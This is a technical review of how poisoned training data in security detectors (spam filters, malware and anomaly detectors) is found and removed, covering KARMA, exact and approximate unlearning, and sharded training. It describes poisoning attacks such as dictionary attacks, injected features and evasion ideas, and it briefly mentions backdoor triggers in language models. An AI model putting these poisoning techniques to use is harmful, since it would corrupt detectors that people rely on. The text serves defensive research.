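KARMA uses many of a detector's mistakes at once to look for poisoned samples. Cao, Yu and colleagues designed it for detectors whose users report errors (*Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning*, 2018). An administrator checks the reports and puts the confirmed errors, along with some correctly classified samples, into a verified set. KARMA then looks for groups of training samples whose removal makes the detector more accurate on that set.

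The search has five steps:

1. KARMA separates the verified errors by their true label and clusters those that share many features.
2. For each cluster of errors, it finds the most similar training sample, which becomes the seed of a suspect group.
3. It enlarges the group by repeatedly adding the training sample that has the most features in common with it. At intervals, it removes the group's influence from a copy of the model and measures accuracy on the verified set. If accuracy falls at the first check, KARMA treats the group as clean. Otherwise the group grows until accuracy stops rising.
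4. When the seeds run out, KARMA starts new groups from the training samples it has not yet examined, so that the search covers the whole training set.
5. It removes each suspect group that still improves accuracy, then starts again with the repaired model. It stops when accuracy reaches the administrator's target or when no further removal helps.

To save time, KARMA first enlarges each group in big steps. Suppose the detector is 70% accurate on the verified set, and removing groups of 100, 200, 300 and 400 samples raises its accuracy to 74%, 79%, 81% and 80%. The best size must lie between 200 and 400, so KARMA searches that range again in steps of 10, then in smaller ones. It stops at the first peak because a larger group would probably include clean samples. It also uses Cao and Yang's unlearning method to update the model after each trial removal instead of retraining it.

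KARMA measures the similarity of two samples by counting only the features they share. When the researchers used ordinary geometric distance instead, the search often failed to restore the detector's accuracy. Two attack emails may share hundreds of words that damage the filter in the same way, yet be far apart by that measure because their other words differ.

### How much poison KARMA found

Cao and colleagues tested KARMA mainly on SpamBayes, using 517,401 Enron emails. They used nine tenths of the emails for training and half of the remainder as an independent test set. They drew the verified set from the other half, taking every email that the poisoned filter misclassified and a tenth of those it classified correctly.

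They created 95 poisoned training sets. In 45 of them, dishonest crowd workers, usually 5% to 30% of all the workers, mislabelled emails, which reduced accuracy to between 15.2% and 51%. The other 50 contained dictionary attacks, with attack emails making up 0.5% to 4% of each set. These emails held only 1,000 to 2,000 words each, far fewer than in the original dictionary attack, but they still cut accuracy from about 95% to between 59.3% and 81.4%.

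| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of poisoned emails found | 98.0% | 99.2% | 99.97% |
| Share of clean emails kept | 85.5% | 90.8% | 94.3% |
| Running time, as a multiple of training time | 3.81 | 6.21 | 34.1 |

After KARMA removed everything it had flagged, accuracy on the independent test set was within 0.9 percentage points of its pre-poisoning level for the mislabelling attacks and within 0.3 points for the dictionary attacks. For an SVM spam filter, the difference was less than 1 point. On a malicious JavaScript detector, KARMA found 98.9% of the poisoned samples and restored accuracy to within 0.9 points.

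These figures are for overall accuracy. Cao and colleagues did not report the detection rate and the false positive rate separately, so an improvement in one could mask a small worsening in the other.

The verified emails are more useful for finding the poisoned samples than as training data, because most of them are unusual cases that the filter got wrong. A filter trained only on them was less than 60% accurate, and adding them to the poisoned training set brought accuracy to less than 70%.

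In these experiments, the verified set included every error in its part of the data, but real users report only some of the errors they see. Cao and colleagues took one mislabelling attack and reduced the number of misclassified emails in the set:

| Misclassified emails in the verified set | Share of poisoned emails found |
|---|---|
| All | 98.2% |
| Half | 98% |
| A third | 96.9% |
| A tenth | 83.2% |
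| A tenth, renewed over three rounds of repair | 98.2% |

For the last row, the researchers repaired the filter, collected a tenth of the errors it still made and ran KARMA again. Three rounds found slightly more of the poison than a single run with a third of the errors, and used no more errors in total. Errors that remain after a partial repair are probably more directly linked to the remaining poison. An operator can therefore start with a few reports and repeat the search as more arrive, although this result comes from a single attack.

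The correctly classified emails in the verified set help KARMA keep clean emails. Without them, KARMA still found at least 97.4% of the poison but kept only 79.3% to 85.7% of the clean emails.

### How much an administrator would have to inspect

Cao and colleagues claimed that when 1% of the samples are poisoned, KARMA reduces manual inspection from the whole training set to 3% of it. They counted 2% for the verified set and 1% for the poisoned samples that KARMA identifies. That total omits the clean samples KARMA flags by mistake, which an administrator would also have to inspect.

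In a training set of 100,000 emails, 1,000 of them poisoned, KARMA would flag 992 of the poisoned emails at the median rates. It would also flag 9.2% of the 99,000 clean ones, or 9,108. The administrator would therefore receive 10,100 emails, about nine in ten of them clean. Together with the verified set, that is roughly 12% of the training data, four times the claimed figure. Even with the highest share of clean emails kept in any experiment, 94.3%, the total would be between 8% and 9%.

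The problem is smaller when there is more poison. Assuming that the median rates apply at every poison fraction, a training set of 100,000 emails gives these results:

| Poison fraction | Poisoned emails flagged | Clean emails flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 496 | 9,154 | 5% |
| 1% | 992 | 9,108 | 10% |
| 10% | 9,920 | 8,280 | 55% |
| 30% | 29,760 | 6,440 | 82% |

KARMA may still take less work than influence functions. According to Cao and colleagues, Koh and Liang's evaluation required an administrator to inspect 30% of the training data when 10% was poisoned. In the table, KARMA flags about 18% of the data at that poison fraction, and the verified set adds another 2%.

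An operator could skip the inspection and discard everything KARMA flags. Cao and colleagues did this in their experiments, and accuracy still recovered. The training set had more than 400,000 emails, so enough evidently remained after a tenth of the clean ones were removed. Some of those were probably mislabelled, since running KARMA on the original training data raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Losing the same share of a small training set may do more harm, and a malware classifier might lose most of its examples of a rare family without much change in overall accuracy.

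KARMA also depends on errors that people notice and report. Users who receive spam will complain, but the victim of a focused attack may never learn that an email went missing. Cao and colleagues did not test KARMA on backdoors, where the only useful errors are malicious files that carry the trigger. They argued that attackers cannot hide from a search that covers every training sample, but they did not test poison designed to evade it. KARMA treats a group of samples as clean if accuracy drops at the first check, so an attacker might try to mix poison with clean samples that the detector needs.

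### Tracing sources instead of samples

Finding poisoned samples can also reveal who supplied them, if the operator recorded where the data came from. The operator can then block the source and examine everything else it contributed. Shan and colleagues considered high precision essential because a wrongly flagged sample could lead to a false accusation.

In federated training, the server receives only the models that participants send, so it may be able to trace poison only to a participant, not to individual samples. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) present FLForensics, which looks for the malicious participants after an attack. They describe it as the first method for tracing poison in federated training. They also confirmed in experiments that defences applied during training often have limited effect when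 the participants' data differ widely or many participants are malicious.

The deletion set is then everything the participant contributed, so the server does not have to find individual poisoned samples. But the detector also loses whatever it learned from that participant's clean data. It may no longer recognise a kind of attack that only that participant had encountered.

Much of the work on tracing individual poisoned samples concerns images. For example, *PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb et al., 2026) traces poisoned images by clustering their features. These methods need separate tests on malware, where attackers have less freedom to edit the samples.

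## Exact unlearning: subtracting samples from a trained detector

Once an operator has a deletion set, they can remove its influence by training a new detector on the remaining data. Cao and Yang found a shortcut that can produce the same detector. Many learning algorithms use only totals over the training data, such as the number of spam emails that contain a word. An operator who has saved these totals can subtract the deleted samples' contributions and recompute the model.

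### Training as a function of sums

Cao and Yang write the training of such a detector as

model = Learn(G₁, G₂, …, Gₘ)

Each G is the sum, over all training samples, of a value g that depends only on the sample's own content and label. If G counts the spam emails that contain a certain word, then g is 1 for each of those emails and 0 for any other email. The idea comes from statistical query learning, a theoretical model in which an algorithm can query statistics about the data but cannot access individual samples.

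To remove a deletion set, the operator works out what its samples contributed and updates every sum:

new G = old G − the sum of g over the deletion set

Subtracting the sum over the deletion set from the sum over all samples leaves the sum over the remaining samples, which is what retraining would compute. Learn therefore gets the same inputs either way and returns the same model. This proof requires the functions g to be fixed before training starts.

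SpamBayes fits this form because its token scores depend only on counts. In the earlier example, 101 attack emails pushed a word's raw score from 0.048 to 0.51. Subtracting them reverses the change:

| | Before the attack | After the attack | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails in training set | 5,000 | 5,101 | 5,000 |
| Ham emails in training set | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Spam emails with the word | 5 | 106 | 5 |
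| Ham emails with the word | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Raw score | 0.048 | 0.51 | 0.048 |

The filter computes its smoothed scores and message scores from the same counts, so those return to their old values too.

The same argument applies to naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. It estimates the probability of a label L as N_L / N, the number of training samples with that label divided by the total number. Deleting one sample with label L should change this to (N_L − 1) / (N − 1). Cao and Yang give (N_L − 1) / N, which doesn't reduce the total. This is probably a slip, because they do reduce the total when they update the probability of a feature. In the example, their formula would give spam a share of 5,000 / 10,101, or 49.5%, instead of 50%. The share of ham would also be 49.5%, so comparing the two labels would still give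 the right result, but the probabilities would no longer add up to 1.

Feature selection works the same way. The chi-squared score of a feature is

χ² = N × (ad − bc)² / ((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a and b count the malicious samples with and without the feature, c and d count the benign samples with and without it, and N is the total. Suppose a feature occurs in 31 of 1,000 malicious scripts and 10 of 1,000 benign ones. Its score is 10.98, so a detector that keeps features scoring above 10.83 just barely keeps it. If an attacker adds 200 malicious scripts without the feature, the score falls to 7.48 and the detector drops the feature. Subtracting those 200 scripts from the counts restores the score to 10.98, and the detector keeps the feature again.

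The operator must therefore keep counts for every feature, including those the detector doesn't currently use. Subtracting a sample also requires its content, so an operator who has already erased the poisoned emails from the archive can no longer work out what to subtract.

Subtracting the poisoned samples also leaves the rest of the training set unchanged. An anomaly detector that screens its own training data may have rejected legitimate samples while it was poisoned, and subtraction does not restore them.

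### Three detectors, poisoned and repaired

Cao and Yang tested their approach on three security detectors. No attacks on these systems' training data were known, so they designed their own:

| Detector | Poison | Detection rate before | After poisoning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zozzle (malicious JavaScript) | 10% | 93.1% | 37.8% | 93.1% |
| Spam filter for Facebook posts | 1.75% | 99.1% | 17.6% | 98.5% |
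| PJScan (malicious PDFs) | 28.2% | 81.5% | 46.2% | 81.5% |

Each experiment added poison to a clean training set and then removed exactly that poison. Retraining on the remaining data therefore reproduced the original detector, so any method that matched retraining was certain to restore the original detection rate. The experiments show that the method works on real software, but they do not test a deletion set that contains mistakes.

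### How the attack on Zozzle worked

Zozzle, a malware detector whose algorithms Microsoft's Bing adopted, looks for features in the structure of a script. It selects them using the chi-squared test with a threshold of 10.83, then classifies scripts with naive Bayes. Zozzle's code was not public, so Cao and Yang used an independent reimplementation. Their benign data came from the 10,000 most popular websites, and Huawei supplied 142,350 malicious scripts. They trained on 90% of the data, and the detector selected 2,398 features from it.

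The attacker submits malicious scripts that contain five features found in no benign script. The scripts are correctly labeled, so a system that checks whether each sample is malicious would accept them. Retraining with these scripts cut the detection rate from 93.1% to 37.8% and the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.3%. After unlearning, the features, the probabilities and both rates were the same as before the attack. Adding unlearning to the detector took 21 lines of code.

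Cao and Yang's explanation of the damage is wrong. They argue that the injected features lower the probability that a script is malicious given a single genuine warning sign F, and that enough of them push it below 50%. Suppose 90 malicious and 10 benign training scripts contain F, so the probability is 90%. If the attacker adds malicious scripts without F, these counts don't change, and the probability stays at 90%. If the added scripts contain F, the probability rises.

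Their formula compares this probability with the probability given both F and an injected feature. The attack makes scripts with the injected feature look more suspicious, which raises the second probability but does not lower the first.

The damage appears when a script contains several genuine warning signs. Naive Bayes then calculates the odds that the script is malicious as

odds = (M / B) × the product over all its features of (mᵢ / M) / (bᵢ / B)

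M and B are the numbers of malicious and benign training scripts, and mᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of each that contain feature i. If the attacker adds A malicious scripts with none of these features, M grows to M + A. The first factor rises, but every factor in the product falls. For a script with k features, the result is

new odds = old odds × (M / (M + A))^(k − 1)

If the attacker increases the number of malicious training scripts by 10%, the detector's odds that a script is malicious stay the same for a script with one feature, but fall to 42% of their old value for a script with 10 features and to about 1% for one with 50. The odds also fall for benign scripts, which fits the drop in false positives.

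The attack can also displace genuine features from the feature set, as in the chi-squared example. Cao and Yang did not measure how much of the loss came from each effect. Unlearning reverses both effects because the products and the feature scores depend on the same counts.

### Restarting iterative learners

Many algorithms learn in repeated steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. K-means clustering, for example, assigns every sample to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats until nothing changes. Each step uses sums, but subtracting a sample from the final sums is not enough, because removing it may change the first step and therefore all the later ones.

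Cao and Yang use a warm restart. They subtract the deleted samples' contributions from the sums behind the final model, then resume the algorithm from that state using only the remaining data. The model usually starts close to where it will converge, so it needs only a few more steps.

Whether a warm restart produces the same model as full retraining depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms, such as SVMs, converge to only one solution, so both methods reach it. Others, such as k-means, can converge to several. For these, Cao and Yang count unlearning as complete if the restart begins from a state that could also have been a random starting point for retraining. Unlearning may be incomplete if retraining could never have started from that state, or if the algorithm fails to converge, but they expected such cases to be rare.

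This standard for k-means allows the poison to have a lasting effect. For example, suppose a training set contains the values 0, 4 and 10, and two centres start on randomly chosen samples. The algorithm can group 4 with either 0 or 10, and both groupings are stable. It groups 4 with 10 for one of the three possible pairs of starting values.

Now an attacker adds three samples at 4.5. The two centres can start on 12 pairs of samples with different values, and 7 of those pairs put 4 in the same group as 10. Deleting the poison and restarting does not move 4 back, because the grouping is still stable. The attack has raised the chance of this outcome from 33% to 58%, and unlearning does not lower it, even though retraining could have produced each result.

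*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition that would rule this out, because it requires unlearning to produce each possible model with the same probability as training without the deleted data. Bourtoule and colleagues also doubt that the summation method works for neural networks. In their view, convergence is not guaranteed when each step depends on earlier ones, and nobody has an efficient way to train complex networks using only statistical queries.

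### The evidence from PJScan

PJScan uses a one-class SVM, whose training converges to a single solution. It learns a sphere around malicious PDF files and flags any new file that falls inside. The attacker adds PDFs that repeat the same harmless command many times, which pulls the sphere away from real malware. Detection fell from 81.5% to 69.3% with 21.8% poisoned data and to 46.2% with 28.2%. Removing the poison and resuming training from the existing model, known as a warm restart, returned detection to 81.5%.

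Cao and Yang had just 65 malicious PDFs and trained on half of them, so the larger attack needed only about a dozen poisoned files. Each test file changes the measured detection rate by at least 1.5 percentage points. Cao and Yang did not report a false positive rate, but this matters less because the theory predicts that unlearning produces the same model as retraining.

Unlearning one file took 2.4 steps on average, while retraining took 42. Even so, unlearning took 156 milliseconds and retraining 157, because starting and closing the program took up nearly all the time. Unlearning would be noticeably faster only with many more files.

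### Why the Facebook filter fell short

The spam filter for Facebook posts is the only detector that did not fully recover. It groups posts with similar text or links into clusters, then classifies each cluster with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the cluster's features. The designers picked these features by hand, so an attacker cannot add new ones.

The data contained 217,802 spam posts and 995,630 legitimate ones. Randomly mislabelled posts made a difference of only about 1%. Cao and Yang's coordinated attack was far more effective. They wrote posts that would form their own cluster and manipulated two of its features, the average time between messages and how well connected the senders were. An attacker can control both by posting more or less often and by adding or removing friends. The effect was small below a poison fraction of 1.7%. At 1.75%, the poisoned posts formed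 their cluster, the tree added a branch for it, and detection fell to 17.6%.

Cao and Yang define the "true positive rate" in this experiment as true spam divided by detected spam, which is precision, but their numbers only make sense as detection rates. They tested on a tenth of the data, which holds about 21,800 spam posts and 99,600 legitimate ones. The original filter had a false positive rate of 0.4%, so it wrongly flagged about 400 legitimate posts. For its precision to be 99.1%, it would have had to catch about 44,000 spam posts, twice as many as the test contained.

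The tree algorithm, C4.5, has no way to delete a sample. Cao and Yang therefore used another algorithm, VFDT, which can add samples to an existing tree, to train the poisoned tree again on the poisoned posts, this time with the opposite labels. Detection rose to 98.5%, and the repaired filter classified 99.4% of test posts the same way as the original. They attribute the remaining difference to changing algorithms, since VFDT and C4.5 build different trees from the same data.

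Adding the poisoned posts again with the opposite label also has a different effect from deleting them. Suppose a branch holds 20 real spam posts and 80 poisoned posts that the filter learned as legitimate. Deleting the poison would leave only the 20 spam posts. Adding the poisoned posts again as spam gives 100 spam posts and 80 legitimate ones. The majority label is correct again, but the labels are still almost evenly mixed, and the tree keeps a branch that it might never have grown without the attack.

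### How much faster subtraction is

Cao and Yang report that unlearning was about 95,000 times faster than retraining for Zozzle and 84,000 times faster for the Facebook filter. These figures are for removing a single sample. An operator has to remove all the poison, and the time grows in proportion to the number of samples:

| | Zozzle | Facebook filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time to retrain | 26 hours | 30 minutes |
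| Time to remove one sample | 0.987 seconds | 0.0215 seconds |
| Poisoned samples (approximate) | 13,700 | 19,100 |
| Time to remove them all | 3.8 hours | 6.8 minutes |
| Speedup | about 7 times | about 4 times |

The number of samples for Zozzle assumes that each benign website counts as one. According to Cao and Yang, retraining Zozzle becomes faster than unlearning when 63% of the training set has to be removed. By the same calculation, retraining the Facebook filter would become faster at about 8%.

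A repair in under four hours instead of 26 is still valuable. The much larger speedup matters when someone removes samples one at a time or tries many small removals, as KARMA does when searching for poison.

Later timings on email show the same decline. Parne, Puppaala and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation on Learning, Polluting, and Unlearning the Spam Emails*, timed a naive Bayes filter trained on 10,000 emails:

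| Emails removed | Retraining | Unlearning | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 160,000 times |
| 1% | 158 seconds | 2.25 seconds | 70 times |
| 10% | 147 seconds | 18.75 seconds | 7.8 times |
| 30% | 117 seconds | 53.67 seconds | 2.2 times |

### Three spam filters with different results

Parne and colleagues also compared how well three kinds of spam filter recover. They used 5,572 text messages and two collections of emails, with 5,728 and 33,701 messages.

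Their naive Bayes filter recovered completely, as expected from the proof. The attack, much like the one on Zozzle, used spam with invented features that no ham contained. With 5% poison, the detection rate fell to 35% on the text messages and to almost nothing on the emails. On the largest collection, overall accuracy dropped from 82.5% to 48.0%, then returned to 82.5% after subtraction.

The decision tree did not. Here the attacker was an online shop that put its name in harmless emails, so that the filter would let its advertising through. Parne and colleagues used VFDT with opposite labels, as in the Facebook experiment, and tested the tree on promotional emails that should all count as spam:

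| Training data | Detection rate before | After poisoning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,572 text messages | 66.6% | 10.1% | 73.0% |
| 5,728 emails | 100% | 25.2% | 86.3% |
| 33,701 emails | 70.8% | 0.02% | 5.7% |

On the text messages, the rate ended up higher than before the attack, which also suggests that the method had not restored the original filter. On the largest collection, the rate barely recovered. Parne and colleagues suggest that the relabelled emails were too few to change the tree's decisions and propose giving them more weight. The operator would then have to choose that weight, with no guarantee that any value reproduces the retrained tree.

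Some of the other decision tree figures are unreliable. Accuracy and detection rate must be equal if every test email is spam, but the reported accuracies after poisoning are far higher than the detection rates. The retraining times also conflict, since the text gives 7,600 seconds to remove 1% of the emails and the table gives 201 seconds.

The third filter, a random forest in which many decision trees vote, resisted poisoning best. With false labels on a fifth of the data, its accuracy fell from 96–98% to 88–94%. To repair it, Parne and colleagues added new trees trained on the poisoned emails with opposite labels, and accuracy rose to just over 96% on all three collections. The poisoned trees remained in the forest, but the new ones outvoted or balanced them. Retraining this forest took about one second, so there was little reason to repair it instead.

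### Decision trees built for deletion

A decision tree can support exact deletion if its designers plan for it. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) introduced DaRE forests, whose trees store the sample counts for every split.

A tree chooses its questions by how well they separate the classes. One common measure is Gini impurity, which is 0 if each answer leads to samples of only one class and 0.5 if both answers lead to an even mix of two classes. Suppose a tree has to divide 50 malicious and 50 benign files. Feature F occurs in 40 malicious and 5 benign files, and feature G in 35 malicious and 5 benign ones. An attacker then adds 10 benign files that contain F but not G:

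| | Impurity if the tree asks about F | Impurity if it asks about G | Better question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.253 | 0.313 | F |
| With 10 poisoned files | 0.347 | 0.294 | G |

When an operator deletes the poisoned files, a DaRE tree subtracts them from its counts and recalculates both values. F is the better question again, so the tree rebuilds everything below this point from the samples stored in its leaves. If the best question had not changed, the tree would have kept it and checked the next question down.

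Rebuilding takes the most computation near the top of the tree, where most of the data passes through. DaRE can therefore choose its top few questions at random, so they hardly depend on the data and rarely need to change. For numerical features, it considers only a small random selection of possible thresholds, so it stores fewer counts.

Brophy and Lowd prove that deleting a sample produces any given forest with the same probability as retraining without it. In experiments on 13 real datasets and one artificial one, deletion was typically 100 to 10,000 times faster than retraining, and predictive performance fell by less than 1%. Deletion is no faster than retraining if the question at the top of every tree changes, but they consider this very unlikely because removing one sample seldom changes which question is best.

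The speedup will probably be smaller for poisoned samples than for the same number of random deletions, though the result is just as exact. The attacker chooses poisoned samples to change the tree, so removing them all is likely to change many of the questions in it back.

Many malware classifiers, including the LightGBM model that Severi and colleagues attacked, use gradient boosting, in which each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Deleting a sample changes the errors that all the later trees learned from, so the trees cannot be repaired independently. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes DeltaBoost, a deletion method for such models. The survey calls DaRE exact, but describes DeltaBoost only as efficient.

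### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that works with any learning algorithm, including neural networks. SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) limits how far a sample's influence can spread:

1. The operator divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains a model on each.
2. The operator divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
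3. To classify a new sample, the models vote.
4. To delete a training sample, the operator goes back to the copy saved before its slice and retrains that one model from there.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times faster than retraining for 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions, and top-5 accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained network reduced that accuracy loss to about two points.

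These are very small deletions compared with a poisoning attack. Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, give the expected number of shards that a batch of B random deletions affects. With S shards, it is

affected shards = S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^B)

With 20 shards, 8 deletions affect about 7 shards, 20 deletions affect about 13, and 60 deletions affect about 19. This agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only when there are fewer than three times as many deletions as shards. The 6,000 poisoned files in Severi and colleagues' experiments would have reached every shard. Slicing would also save little time, because the first slice of each shard would probably contain poison.

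An operator can avoid this by choosing which samples go in each shard instead of distributing them at random. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data that people are most likely to ask to have deleted. For a detector, that could mean keeping public submissions and user reports in a few separate shards. An attack through those sources would then corrupt only a few models' votes, and the operator would have to retrain only those models. But they would train on a narrower range of samples than the rest.

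Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion but leaves less data for each model. The loss of accuracy on common samples can be small, and *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) reports a drop of less than 0.7 points on three datasets. Rare malware is more of a concern, because if an operator spread the 48 Mobisec samples in Yang and colleagues' Android dataset over 20 shards, each model would train on only two or three. *IDSISA* (2026) presents a variant of SISA meant to recover some of the accuracy lost to sharding.

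Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for people who want their data deleted. They did not consider poisoning in their work, and thought SISA's guarantee was far stricter than a poisoned model needs. Recent studies have applied it to detectors. *A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework for Power Transformer Inter-Turn Short-Circuit Fault Localization* (2026) tested it on a system that locates faults in electrical transformers, after failed sensors had corrupted the training data. Full retraining without the corrupted data raised accuracy from 97.46% to 99.78%, and SISA also raised it to nearly 100%. The corruption was accidental, not an attack, and had done little damage.

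*Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection Using Multi-Shard SISA* (2026) tested deletion from a ransomware detector. With five shards, the F1 score was 0.980 before the deletions and 0.979 after five rounds that each removed 1% of the data. The aim was privacy, so the test shows that deleting samples did little harm, but it doesn't show that deletion can repair a poisoned detector. Retraining one shard usually took about 6 seconds, while training all the models took 83 seconds with 5 shards and 326 seconds with 20. These comparisons overstate the time SISA saves, because the total training time grows with the number of shards. A single model without shards would be a fairer baseline.

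### Recent exact methods

Tavory and colleagues reused Cao and Yang's idea of subtracting from stored sums. Their method, QSS, trains a simple base model and a sorting scheme on a small random part of the data, usually 0.5%, then freezes both. The scheme assigns similar inputs to the same bin. For each bin, the system stores the number of samples and the sum of the base model's errors on them, and it uses the average error to correct future predictions. To delete a sample, the system subtracts its count and error from the totals for its bins. If the sample was in the 0.5% used to train the base model and sorting scheme, the system has to rebuild everything.

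They tested QSS on 15 datasets. On those with few classes, it deleted a sample 4 to 483 times faster than SISA on average, including the time spent on occasional rebuilds. On KDD Cup, a dataset of network connections used in intrusion detection research, it was about 6 times faster and was 99.9% accurate, compared with 99.4% for SISA.

These results are for a version that removes only a sample's label. The poisoned input can still affect how the scheme sorts other samples, so repairing a poisoned detector calls for the stricter version, which removes both the input and the label but is less accurate.

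Large deletions are also a problem for QSS. The operator can keep p independent copies so that one can take over while another is being rebuilt. If r is the share of data in the frozen part, a batch of B deletions forces all the copies to rebuild at once with probability

(1 − (1 − r)^B)^p

With three copies and r at 0.5%, the formula from Tavory and colleagues puts this probability above 1% at 49 deletions and above 99% at 1,300, although they claim that it takes more than 1,300 deletions to exceed 1%. Removing thousands of poisoned samples would therefore almost always mean a full rebuild. An operator might avoid this by building the frozen part only from trusted data, so that poison from other sources never enters it.

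*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) presents an algorithm that reduces the work of unlearning by training on far fewer samples than SISA or full retraining. It matched their initial accuracy and needed less memory and time for deletions.

Exact deletion is also possible for part of a neural detector. An operator can take a network that someone else has trained, freeze it, and use it only to turn each sample into a list of numbers. A linear classifier then learns from these lists. With ridge regression, a common way to fit such a classifier, the weights are

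w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X holds one list per row, y holds the labels, and λ is a constant that keeps the weights small. XᵀX and Xᵀy are both sums over samples, so the operator can subtract the deletion set's terms from each and recompute w, as in Cao and Yang's method. Tavory and colleagues cite two methods of this kind, from 2025 and 2026, and recommend them where a linear classifier is accurate enough.

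Subtracting a sample removes its effect only from the linear classifier. If the frozen network was also trained on poisoned data, the poison's effect on that network remains. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that exact methods usually require a particular training procedure, so they do not apply to large models already trained in the ordinary way.

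## Approximate unlearning in neural detectors

If an operator trained a neural detector in the ordinary way and does not want to retrain it, they can only approximate the result of retraining. This often fails even when they have a complete list of the poisoned samples.

### Why subtraction does not work

A neural network learns in many small steps. In each step, the training program takes a batch of samples and calculates the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the model's errors grow fastest. It then moves the parameters θ a short distance the opposite way:

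new θ = θ − η × ∇loss(batch, θ)

Here η is the step size and ∇ is the gradient, which is a sum over the samples in the batch. The gradient also depends on θ, which depends on every earlier batch, so a poisoned sample in the first batch changes all the later steps, including those that use only clean samples. If an operator saved each sample's contribution to the gradient and later subtracted those of the poisoned sample, these indirect effects would remain.

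A method called Amnesiac attempts something close to this subtraction. It saves the parameter updates during training and later reverses those from batches that contained deleted samples. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), a comparison of 23 unlearning methods, tested it on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network trained on the 50,000 small training images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. The saved updates took up 428 GB. After Amnesiac deleted 1,000 random images, the network's accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 92.9% for one retrained without them. With batches of 128, about 92% of batches would contain at least one of those images, so reversing them also removes much of what the network learned from the other images.

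### Four ways to adjust the parameters

Other approximate methods start from the finished model and try to move its parameters to where retraining would have put them. The simplest is to continue training on the remaining data:

new θ = θ − η × ∇L(remaining)

L is the average loss on the samples in brackets. Further training on clean data is meant to gradually remove the poison's influence, but it can fail in a linear spam filter that has a separate weight for a word found only in poisoned emails. Once the operator deletes those emails, no remaining email contains the word, so the loss gradient for its weight is zero and further training leaves the weight unchanged. In a neural network, a trigger shares parameters with ordinary features, so clean training may weaken the backdoor. It slowly did so in language models that Souly and colleagues had taught to switch from English to German.

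Gradient ascent uses the deletion set instead. It reverses the sign of the training step, making the model worse at fitting the poisoned samples:

new θ = θ + η × ∇L(deletion set)

This acts directly on the poison, but there is no obvious point at which to stop. A third method, NegGrad+, combines the two in the hope that the remaining data will keep the model accurate:

new θ = θ − η × (β × ∇L(remaining) − (1 − β) × ∇L(deletion set))

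The constant β sets the balance and is usually close to 1. SCRUB, a related method, uses the poisoned model as a teacher. It trains a second model to match the teacher's outputs on the remaining data and diverge from them on the deletion set.

The fourth method uses influence functions, which can also estimate how removing samples would change the parameters themselves:

new θ = θ + (1/n) × H⁻¹ × (the sum of h over the deletion set)

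As before, n is the number of training samples, h is a sample's gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. At the end of training, the samples' gradients roughly cancel out. Removing the deletion set leaves gradients that no longer cancel, and the formula estimates how far the parameters must move until they do.

The estimate gets worse as the deletion set grows. A centroid detector illustrates this, although it doesn't need approximate unlearning. If the poison makes up a share f of the training data and has moved the centre by a distance D, the formula moves the centre back by only (1 − f) × D. The uncorrected part is 1% of the displacement with 1% poison, and 28.2% with the share used in the larger attack on PJScan. Calculating H from the remaining data alone would fix this example, but in a neural network H also changes as the parameters move.

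H is also very large, with 121 trillion entries for a network of 11 million parameters, so practical methods approximate it. First-order methods replace H⁻¹ with a small constant, which turns the update into a single step of gradient ascent.

An operator can also correct a poisoned sample instead of deleting it. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues developed updates of this kind in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021). The first-order version is

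new θ = θ − τ × (the sum of ∇loss(corrected samples) − the sum of ∇loss(poisoned samples))

where τ is the small constant. The repair of the Facebook spam filter added the poisoned posts again with the opposite labels but left the originals in place. This update estimates the effect of replacing them.

### Correcting an anomaly detector in use

In *Lifelong Anomaly Detection Through Unlearning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2019) developed approximate unlearning for anomaly detectors that learn only from normal data. Once such a detector is in use, analysts inspect some of its verdicts and find mistakes. The operator can correct a false alarm by training the detector on the normal sample it flagged, but to correct a missed attack, the operator has to make the detector fit that attack less well.

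Du and colleagues aimed to correct the detector's wrong verdicts, whereas Cao and Yang aimed to match the model that retraining would produce. An attack that the detector missed may never have been in its training data. But in a boiling frog attack, the samples that the detector wrongly accepts become training data, so Du and colleagues' method is relevant there.

Du and colleagues had to solve two problems, which they called exploding loss and catastrophic forgetting. The loss can explode because it has no upper limit. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs a value of 1 as 0.9, and its loss is the squared error. If each step of gradient ascent moves the output directly with a step size of 0.1, the error grows by 20% per step, from 0.1 to 0.62 after 10 steps and about 910 after 50. The autoencoder uses the same parameters to reconstruct normal data, so it would soon raise false alarms on everything.

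One simple safeguard is to minimise

max(0, B − loss)

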